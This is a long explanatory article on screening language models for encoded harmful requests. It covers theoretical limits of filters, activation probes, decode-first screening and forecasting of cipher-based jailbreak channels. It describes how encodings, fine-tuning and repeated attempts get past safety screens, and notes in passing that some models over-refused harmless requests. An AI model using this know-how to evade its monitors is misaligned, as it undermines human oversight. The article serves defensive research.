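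The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was easy to misread because its abstract said that disguised prompts could fool "any efficient filter". In cryptography, "efficient" often covers any program that runs in polynomial time, which includes filters slower than the model. Only the body of the paper said that the filter must be much faster than the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) is the retitled ICLR version, and its abstract says that the input result holds when there is a "computational asymmetry" between filter and model. The main theorem stayed essentially the same.

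Both versions conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety, and the later one adds that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that an external filter much faster than the model cannot be guaranteed to work for every model. It does not establish a spending ratio or how often a particular filter fails. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also overstates the theorem. Researchers have shown, however, that the gap in computation between filter and model matters in commercial systems.

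Other proofs set limits that don't depend on speed. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rules. No algorithm can do this for a rule against programs that would ever take a harmful action. If answers have a maximum length, as they do in practice, a perfect filter exists in principle but might be too slow to use. Like Ball and colleagues' theorem, this result gives no minimum average error rate. The US standards agency, NIST, reports another proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attack.

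### A gap in computing time and a gap in knowledge

A filter can fail to decode a message because it never learned the encoding or because it doesn't have enough time, and these two failures need different remedies.

| | Knowledge gap | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An unfamiliar letter substitution | A time-lock puzzle |
| What the screen lacks | The rule, or practice in applying it | Time to carry out the steps |
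| Does training help? | Yes | No, if the steps have no shortcut |
| Does parallel hardware help? | It isn't needed | Hardly |

Filters miss messages in shift ciphers, Morse code and Base64 because they don't know how to decode them. A model can decode each letter of a shift cipher independently, so it could in principle decode a thousand letters at once. A small filter can learn to do this, or a developer can give it a software decoder. Layering one cipher on another adds a little computation, but far less than the long chain of steps in a time-lock puzzle. The theorem therefore doesn't explain failures on these encodings, even when the filter is much smaller than the model it guards.

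The number of consecutive steps matters more for a true compute gap than the size of the model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper limits on how many consecutive operations Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in producing one token. The limit is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only about 2.6 times as high.

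Written reasoning adds far more sequential computation, because the model can use each token it writes as the starting point for the next. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can chain up to 1,000 rounds of computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on repeated squaring, the operation in Rivest's puzzle. Models that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded with only a few layers, while models that had to answer at once needed far more layers or failed.

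The compute gap is likely to be widest when the model reasons at length but the filter must decide immediately. Letting even a small filter reason too would narrow the gap, but it would delay every answer the filter checked.

Tools also change the comparison. The Belgian programmer's PC averaged roughly 700,000 squarings a second, far more than a language model could write out as text. A small filter that can run ordinary software could therefore open some puzzles faster than a large model without tools. But if the guarded model is an agent that can run programs for hours, it can open puzzles that no filter could open in a second. A filter that also checks the agent's work in progress could catch the request once the agent has written it out in plain text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only filters that examine the model's input.

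To tell whether a filter lacks knowledge or compute, testers can train it on harmless text in the encoding without giving it more time to reason. If it can then decode new messages, it lacked knowledge. If it can't, the cause could still be poor training or a model that is too small, so testers should also try giving it more time. If extra time alone improves its decoding, that would suggest a compute gap, although a better decoding method might close the gap without the extra time.

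## Screening with the guarded model's own internal activations

Ball and colleagues' theorem about input filters doesn't apply to filters that have access to the internals of the guarded model. The simplest such filters are activation probes. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model has correctly interpreted an encoded request, its activations should carry some of the request's meaning. A very small classifier that reads those activations might then detect the harm without being able to decode anything itself.

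In that case, a probe would largely avoid the capability gap. A separate screening model has to learn each new encoding that the guarded model can read, but a probe directly uses the guarded model's own ability to read it. This works only if a simple classifier can detect the harmful meaning in the activations early enough to stop the answer.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes a score after each token *t*:

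*pₜ* = σ(*w* · *hₜ* + *b*)

Here *hₜ* is the list of activations at that token, and *w* is a list of weights, one per activation. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the total into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and *b* is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Training adjusts the weights and *b* until the scores match the labels on example exchanges, and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

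The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate screening model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

They made two changes to the basic method. The first was smoothing, because a single odd token can produce a high score. During training, they averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens before applying σ. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

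The second change was to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless question about laboratory equipment, and only one go on to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. The weighted loss instead gives more weight to tokens that the probe scores highly. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and still learn to react to what follows, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. Each change improved detection, and using both worked best.

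### A probe compared with separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with the two separate classifiers from their earlier cascade, a small first-stage classifier and a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested all three on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small classifier and almost as few as the Haiku one. Its attack success rate was about 1.4%, which rose when the probe used fewer of the model's layers.

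The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different errors. Their scores agreed less closely than those of the two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers.

A probe that detects meanings a separate classifier can't decode would produce this pattern, but any two classifiers that work in different ways might also produce it. The published results don't separate encoded attacks from other attacks. The test also replayed old attacks, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work against people trying to fool it.

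### The production system

Cunningham and colleagues then built a system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checks every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. The system used about an eighth of the computing power of their earlier two-stage cascade, which had no probe.

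Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. At the earlier cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up one or two serious vulnerabilities, so the results show that the new system gives similar protection for much less computing power, but not that it is safer.

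The Haiku classifier screens only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so if the probe gives an encoded exchange a low score, no other part of the system checks it.

### Harm that a model detects but doesn't refuse

A probe can help only if the harm is detectable in the activations even when the model fails to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues found that it often is. They trained linear probes on the three small open models from their *Minionese* tests, using the harmful requests and a matched harmless version of each. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%.

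In languages with a moderate or small amount of training text, such as Hindi and Swahili, the probes' AUROC was generally at least 85% from the early layers onward, even in conditions where the models mostly failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes approached chance in the late layers of all three models. Ifebi and colleagues infer that refusal fails either because the model represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal or because the representation itself breaks down. A probe could make up for only the first kind of failure.

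Saying that the model "represents the harm" may overstate the result. The researchers made each harmless request by replacing the harmful phrase in a harmful request, so a probe could do well by detecting certain words, even if the activations don't encode the sentence's meaning. The results are also correlational, because nobody changed the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed too.

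Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so their results don't show that a probe trained in English would work in Swahili. The activation patterns that marked harm differed between languages. In the rarest languages, they were nearly at a right angle to the English pattern, so they had almost nothing in common with it.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using the layer where translations of the same sentence had the most similar activations. The training data covered about half of a set of 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. The classifier averaged 82% accuracy on the languages and ciphers left out of training. Across the whole set, it was 86% accurate in the natural languages but only 73% in the ciphers, where the model's activations for an encoded sentence resembled those for the original much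 less than those for a translation did.

These averages probably overstate the classifier's performance, because five of the seven translated tests appear to contain only harmful prompts. On the two that also include harmless prompts, it scored about 72% in the languages and ciphers it hadn't been trained on, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Ciphers that the probe hasn't seen

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) has the most direct test of whether a probe benefits from the guarded model's reading ability. He, Sel and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then gave the model text in five ciphers that it couldn't read. The probe's AUROC was about 60%, not far above chance. They then left the probe unchanged and fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, as an attacker with access to a fine-tuning service might. AUROC rose to as much as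 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. The improvement came from the model's new ability to decode the ciphers.

AUROC measures only how reliably harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. A deployed probe also needs a threshold, and a cipher could lower all the scores so that few harmful texts reach it, even if they still almost always score higher than harmless ones. Before relying on such a probe, testers should check how many encoded texts it flags at the threshold already in use.

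An earlier study, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), illustrates the difference. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B to read and answer in different ciphers. A probe trained only on plain text had low accuracy on the ciphers, a measure that depends on a threshold. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data greatly improved its accuracy, and each further family helped a little more.

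The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the final probe detected. The researchers compared the probe with a Claude model told to watch for encoded messages, and with the fine-tuned copy judging its own input.

| Type of encoding | In the probe's training? | Probe | Claude model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter substitution | No, but similar ones were | 96.8 | 100 | 99.7 |
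| Grid cipher | No | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Message hidden in ordinary-looking text, version 1 | Yes | 100 | 45.8 | 87.4 |
| Message hidden in ordinary-looking text, version 2 | No, but version 1 was | 99.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

The Claude model caught every message that looked like a cipher, which only requires recognizing that the text looks encoded, but it missed many that looked like normal writing. The probe did well on both. Messages hidden in normal-looking writing are the hardest case for a weak external screen, so the probe's success on them is probably the study's best evidence for probes.

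However, every encoded prompt in the test was harmful and the harmless ones were in plain language, so a probe that detected only that the model was decoding something would have scored just as well. This could also explain why including one family of ciphers in training helped so much. Testing the probe on harmless prompts in the same ciphers would show whether it detects harm or only decoding.

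### When the model only half understands

Both the probe and the attacker depend on the guarded model understanding the encoding. If the model can't read it at all, the probe has nothing to detect, but the model can't give a useful answer either. If the model reads it fluently, the results from He and colleagues suggest that a probe can work nearly as well as on plain text.

The uncertain cases lie between these two, where a model might understand just enough of a request to give a useful answer while the signs of harm in its activations are still too weak for the probe to detect. The Yoruba and Zulu results show that such signals can fade in some languages that models partly understand, but not that the answers were useful, since *Minionese* measured only non-refusals. He et al. compared a model that couldn't read the ciphers with one trained to read them, and didn't test the stages in between.

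Testers could study those stages with harmless text by training a probe to recognise a topic such as cooking, then sending the model questions about cooking in increasingly difficult encodings. If the model gives useful answers at a difficulty where the probe still misses the topic, an attacker could exploit that gap. If the probe recognises the topic first, developers could use it as a warning that a channel is about to open. The result might not carry over exactly to harmful requests, but it would show whether the probe's ability to recognise the topic or the model's ability to answer tends to come first.

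A probe that checks only the prompt could miss a request that the model has to decode letter by letter as it writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that check only the prompt. Anthropic's production probe continues to check as the model writes, but if the request's meaning forms late in the answer, the user may already have received part of it.

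Holding back each token until the probe has scored it reduces this risk. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. With the probe on its own processor and 64 simultaneous users, text generation slowed by only 0.6%. The probe still detected a smaller share of harmful answers than of harmful requests.

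### Missed attacks and false alarms

Probes can fail on kinds of input that were missing from their training, even when the guarded model understands them. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design missed 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. Another design, which used the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3%. When a second model rewrote the attacks as stories, the better probe missed 42%, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. On a set of public jailbreaks, the probe did better, missing 2.4% compared with Gemini's 8.7%.

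Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. Sending the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probes or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers say their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Alfano and colleagues report the newest results, from November 2026. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a memory of earlier tokens. On long agent transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. But the probe was trained on about a million labelled passages and Kimi K3 was given only instructions, so training may explain much of the difference. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did slightly better than the probe at low false positive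 rates.

In a replay of recorded jailbreaks, the probe reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't measure how well the probe would resist someone who could test attacks against it. Even without that feedback, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test.

Probes can also raise false alarms. Cunningham et al. found that their probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. He et al. attribute such errors to probes that react to a few technical terms. Their own probe flags an exchange only when several stretches of text support the verdict. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected about 36% more harmful exchanges than earlier token-by-token probes, but it still performed poorly on long professional conversations full of technical language.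 *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) cites a similar finding about regulatory compliance, where probes and guard models often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the situation.

The thresholds in these studies are also looser than a large chat service could accept. The 93.1% figure comes from a setting that flagged 5.4% of harmless test records, many of them deliberately difficult. The same setting flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, about eleven times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. However, a session contains many exchanges, so a probe has more chances to raise a false alarm.

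### Having the guarded model decode the text first

A developer can also ask the guarded model to restate each request in plain language, then give the result to an ordinary screening model. The guarded model does the decoding, so the developer doesn't need a separate program for each encoding. This method also produces text that a human reviewer can check, whereas a probe produces only a score.

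Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested screening a model's own restatement of a request, using two small models that accept images and text. They used 100 harmful requests in eleven encodings, five in text and six in images. The guarded model first copied out any text in the image, then restated the request in one or two sentences without answering it. One of five guard models then screened the restatement. If the restatement passed, the guarded model answered the original request.

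Decoding first sharply reduced the success of most encodings individually. Guards that accept only text blocked none of the requests in images before decoding, and 67% to 90% once they received the text. Decoding first helped much less against an attacker who can try every encoding and needs only one to work. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the eleven encodings, with the best guard in each case.

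| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 94% |
| Guard alone | 66% | 82% |
| Guard with decoding first | 68% | 70% |

The problem was partly that the restatements lost information. The copied image text kept about 80% of the important words in the original requests, but the restatements kept only 40%. For one text encoding, guards blocked 97% of the requests in plain text, 43% when they were encoded, and only 18% to 27% when they were restated. A short summary can make a harmful request sound milder than it is. A more capable model might restate requests more faithfully, but the study didn't test one.

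Also screening the text from before the restatement lowered the attack success rate to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard and the guarded model. But with most of the guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of a set of harmless requests. These were borderline requests chosen because models often refuse them, and the two guarded models refused 26% and 60% of them without any guard. Ordinary users would therefore see far fewer refusals. Still, no combination kept the attack success rate at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of these harmless requests.

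Decoding first also requires at least one extra call to the guarded model for every request. A developer could avoid most of these calls by decoding only messages that a lightweight filter marks as probably encoded, but the filter would miss messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The guarded model may also refuse to restate a harmful request, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done in some of Maskey and colleagues' decoding tests. The system should treat such a refusal as a reason for closer screening instead of passing the original message on.

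## Forecasting the next channels

Developers can add decoders, retrain screens and test probes before they release a new model, but they need to know which encodings to prepare for.

### What a forecast should state

A useful forecast names an encoding family, a model generation, a probability for each of the four conditions, and a date for checking the result. A forecast that "models will read more ciphers next year" will almost certainly come true, but it is too vague for a developer to act on.

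| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Encoding family | Random letter substitutions, with the key in the prompt |
| Model generation | The developer's next large model, at its default reasoning setting |
| The model decodes the request | 0.8 |
| It doesn't refuse, given that it decoded the request | 0.1 |
| The answer is useful, given both of those | 1 |
| The screen misses the exchange, given all of that | 0.05 |
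| Scoring date | 30 days after release |

The example covers a whole family of encodings, so testers can score the forecast on mappings that nobody has used before. Treating every answer as useful is cautious and matches the advice of Zhu and colleagues not to rely on a jailbreak tax for the strongest models.

The *Brier score* is a common way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

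The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that the next model will decode at least 90% of a set of harmless sentences. The score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it does and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

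The Brier score poorly separates forecasts of very rare events. If 0.4% of requests get through, a forecaster who always says 0.4% will average 0.00398, and one who always says zero will average 0.00400. Testers should therefore score each condition separately, checking the refusal forecast only on requests that the model decoded and the screening forecast only on useful harmful answers.

### Clues to what the next model will read

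How often an encoding appears in training text is a natural first clue to whether it will become a jailbreak channel. Frequency accounted for most of GPT-4's results on the 25 shift ciphers, but McCoy and colleagues were explaining existing scores, not predicting a later model's. Outsiders also have to estimate frequency from public collections such as C4, because developers seldom release their training data. And frequency can't rank newly invented encodings, which all have a frequency of zero.

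Token counts are easier to obtain and are a rough guide to the jailbreak tax, but they can't explain why strong models read Morse code and not the Bacon cipher, which is about as long. They also don't seem to predict which translated requests will get past refusal training. Zhang and colleagues compared ten languages and found almost no correlation (0.011) between a translation using more tokens than the English and the request being unexpectedly unsafe in that language.

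Smaller models in the same family give more direct evidence. If a small model gets most letters of a cipher right, a larger one trained in a similar way will probably do better. A score of zero is much harder to interpret, because the larger model might read the cipher well or fail completely too.

A developer can also let the current model reason for longer and treat its score as a preview of the next model's score at normal effort. The evidence for this is indirect. Extra reasoning reduced the average jailbreak tax for Claude Opus 4.6, but the reasoning models in CipherBank did worse than their ordinary counterparts on text written backwards. The preview could therefore rank the encodings incorrectly, even if it gets the general direction of progress right.

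### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers have found two ways to get information out of models that score close to zero.

One is to fine-tune small models on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, described a model's score on a task with a simple formula:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so it falls as models improve. *B* is the score from guessing, and *E* is the loss at which the model starts to do better than guessing. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raises *E*, so a weaker model can show some ability. The researchers fine-tuned on different amounts of data, measured how *E* changed, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

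Researchers used versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that were at or near guessing level on four standard tests to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start to improve. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point. However, the method worked only with models that had already used about a quarter of the training compute needed for improvement to start on two of the tests, and about half on the other two. A new generation of models may use far more than four times the compute of the last.

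The other approach is to make the test easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution and varied how much they revealed. Even weak models scored above zero with enough help, and accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(*β₁C* + *β₂H* + *β₃*))

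*C* is the logarithm of the model's training compute or size, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is the same S-shaped function that probes use. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data, including a floor *F* for models that can't do the task at all. To predict how a larger model will do without help, they enter its *C* and set *H* to zero.

In their most detailed test, they fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute. It predicted the target's score on school maths problems to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard fit, which used the same small models but no hints, was 13 points too low. Over all the model families and tests in the comparison, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. Some standard fits failed badly. One used two small Qwen2.5 models to predict a score of nearly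 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%.

The most accurate version of the method needs several training runs at each size and a stronger "teacher" model to influence each token. Its average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when most sizes had only one run. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested maths and general knowledge, and left safety tests to future work.

Ciphers should suit this method, because testers who encode a text themselves know the solution. They could give a model "Wkh oleudub rshqv dw qlqh" along with the first two words of the plaintext, "The library", and see whether it can finish the sentence. A model may guess "opens at nine" from the hint without reading the cipher, so testers could pair the same hints with random letters and subtract the score that models get from guessing alone.

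### Fits to standard benchmarks

Outsiders usually can't fine-tune a closed model or see how much compute went into it, but they can look up its benchmark scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families. Three underlying factors, roughly corresponding to general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. They then used these factors to predict scores on other tasks, fitting on the weaker models and testing on the stronger ones.

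Two of Ruan and colleagues' tasks resemble decoding. On word unscrambling, which means putting shuffled letters back in order, the forecasts matched the stronger models' performance well. On converting text to or from the phonetic alphabet, the forecasts got the general shape right but not the exact trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not have covered the skills this task needs, and the same could easily be true of an unusual cipher.

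They also published their formulas in advance, and the forecasts held up reasonably well when they checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They could also use weak models to predict the gain that stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning, which offers some support for using reasoning effort as a clue.

Forecasts of this kind often fail, so nobody should trust one without checking it on the task in question. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. Some tasks followed a clear trend in one research group's tests but not in another's on the same benchmark. Cipher scores also depend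 heavily on the prompt, so a forecaster should keep the prompt fixed across models, then repeat the fit with a different prompt.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law predicts benchmark accuracy well if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays the same. A developer can keep that ratio fixed in its own test models, but an outsider comparing released models can't. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to extend accuracy curves. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped fit. It relies partly on a model's earlier scores, so it has less information when those scores are all zero.

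### Predicting refusals with a model from exam research

Decoding is only one of the four conditions. To study refusal, Zhang and colleagues borrowed *item response theory*, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe response:

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

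| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | How safe the model is in general |
| *δ* | How much safer or less safe it is in this language |
| *β* | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| *γ* | How much harder this language makes requests in general |
| *τ* | How much harder this language makes this particular request |
| *α* | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

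Suppose *α* is 1, *θ* is 2, *δ* is 0, *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.3 and *τ* is 0.2. The total is 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) gives a 73% chance of a safe response. If the request is unusually hard in this language, so *τ* rises to 2.2, the total is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. An average attack success rate would not show whether the model, the language or the request was responsible.

The researchers scored the model's predictions with AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes. Here it is the chance that a random safe response gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. They hid part of the data in three ways and compared the model with simple averages of past results.

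| Hidden data | Item response model | Best simple average |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| All models from one family | 0.834 | 0.863 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.940 comes from pooling the random tests. These tests only involve filling gaps in a table of known models, languages and requests, which is much easier than forecasting.

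The result for a hidden language is closer to the problem of a new encoding. The score of 0.875, which ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 depending on the language, shows that the model can predict which requests will cause trouble for which models. But each test covered a single language, so a wrong guess about that language's overall difficulty would hardly change the ranking of responses within it. The score therefore doesn't show that the model can predict how unsafe a new language will be overall, which is what a developer would most want to know about a new cipher.

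A simple lookup did better than the item response model at predicting how an unfamiliar family of models would respond, a task closer to forecasting a new release. The lookup used the rate at which other models had responded safely to the same request in the same language. The item response model had no data for estimating how safe the new family was. A developer forecasting its own next model would have results from earlier versions, but the study didn't test that case.

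Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in *τ*, so most of it came from particular combinations of request and language. This limits forecasts for a whole language or encoding, because a forecast could get the average refusal rate right and still miss the few requests that nearly always succeed.

Testers could use the same equation for ciphers by replacing the language with an encoding. They would first have to remove garbled answers, which would otherwise count as safe. These were rare in this study but are common with ciphers.

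### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) predicted jailbreak success from the difference in ability between the attacking model and its target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers imitated human red-teamers, using tactics such as role play and emotional appeals. Each pairing covered 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request for each attack method.

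The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and converted the scores with the function logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For the typical target, the fitted line was:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If attacker and target are equally able, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 62% on the exam and the target 80%, the gap is −0.90 and the predicted rate drops to about 9%.

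The curve for Qwen2.5 models also closely matched the results for newer closed models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had left out of the fit. But four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores suggested. Panfilov and colleagues think this is because of the models' safety training, which made some of them refuse harmless requests too. With those four left out, the target's ability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable it was, compared with the one tenth that Davies reported. The difference may be partly because Panfilov's team gave every target the same safety instructions and used attackers that were less capable than many of the targets.

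The capability gap between attackers and the guarded model is different from the gap between that model and the one screening it. When a developer improves only the guarded model, both gaps widen. Persuasion should then become less effective, but encoded exchanges can become harder for the screening model to detect.

The curve probably has little bearing on encodings in any case. Persuading a model takes skill, and in this study attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in subjects such as psychology than to their scores in science and engineering. Encoding a message doesn't require that skill, because a short program can do it.

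### From one try to a thousand

The example forecast at the start gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or one success in 250 tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be 1 − 0.996^1000, or about 98%.

Real tries are not independent, because an attacker who repeats a request faces the same guarded model, screen and difficulties each time. If the first hundred tries fail, the request is probably one of the hard ones, and the next hundred are likely to fail too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses this dependence exactly: the covariance between two tries at the same problem equals the variance of the success rate across problems, so it is zero only if every problem has the same success rate.

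*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined 159 harmful requests and found that the chance of success on any single request approached 100% exponentially fast as the number of tries grew. The average success rate over all the requests usually rose much more slowly, following a power law, because the hardest requests lowered the average.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, *α* and *β*, to describe how success rates vary between requests. The average success rate is *α* / (*α* + *β*). With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 24.9, the average is still 0.004, but most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed often. An attacker who tries one randomly chosen request 1,000 times has only a 31% chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling the number of tries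 reduces the chance of failure by just 7%. If the attacker instead picks a new request at random for every try, the chance of success is 98% again.

The answer also depends on what the probabilities in the forecast mean. A probability of 0.8 for decoding could mean that the model will read 80% of requests, or that there is an 80% chance it can read the encoding at all and a 20% chance that every try fails. The probability for the screen is ambiguous in the same way.

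| What the numbers mean | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 0.4% chance | 98% |
| The attacker repeats one request, and requests differ as in the beta example | 31% |
| 0.8 is the chance that the model can read the encoding at all | 79% |
| 0.05 is the chance that the screen misses this encoding every time | 5% |

A forecast should therefore state whether each number is a share of requests or a degree of confidence about the whole encoding. Ideally it would give both, such as an 80% chance that the model will decode at least nine requests in ten.

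The developer also partly controls the number of tries. With a miss rate of 5%, the screen blocks an average of 19 harmful answers for each one it misses. A developer that suspends accounts after repeated blocks can stop many attackers long before their thousandth try, although determined attackers may open new accounts.

Developers can estimate the risk from large numbers of requests by testing a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, even when the likelihood was tiny, and how the highest likelihood grew as more requests were sampled. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The method assumes that the logarithm of this chance shrinks toward zero by the same proportion, here a third, with each tenfold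 increase in requests. It would predict about 5% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

One method uses samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to set a precise limit. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample and that attackers don't adapt. It forecasts the risk from heavier use of an existing model, so it can't replace a forecast of what the next model will be able to read.

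### Whether a weaker screen can make the forecast

A screening model can rate some of the clues itself by counting tokens, recognising that a text looks encoded, and comparing it with familiar encodings. Its training data may also include descriptions of a certain cipher as easy. But when the model can't decode a text, it can't test whether a stronger model will, and surface features alone would have given Morse code and the Bacon cipher similar ratings.

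Testers don't need the screen to decode anything, however, because they can encode harmless sentences with a program and automatically compare each model's output with the originals. They can give the same encoded sentences to the screen and to the guarded model, or to an early version of its successor. The encodings to examine first are those that the guarded model can decode and the screen can't.

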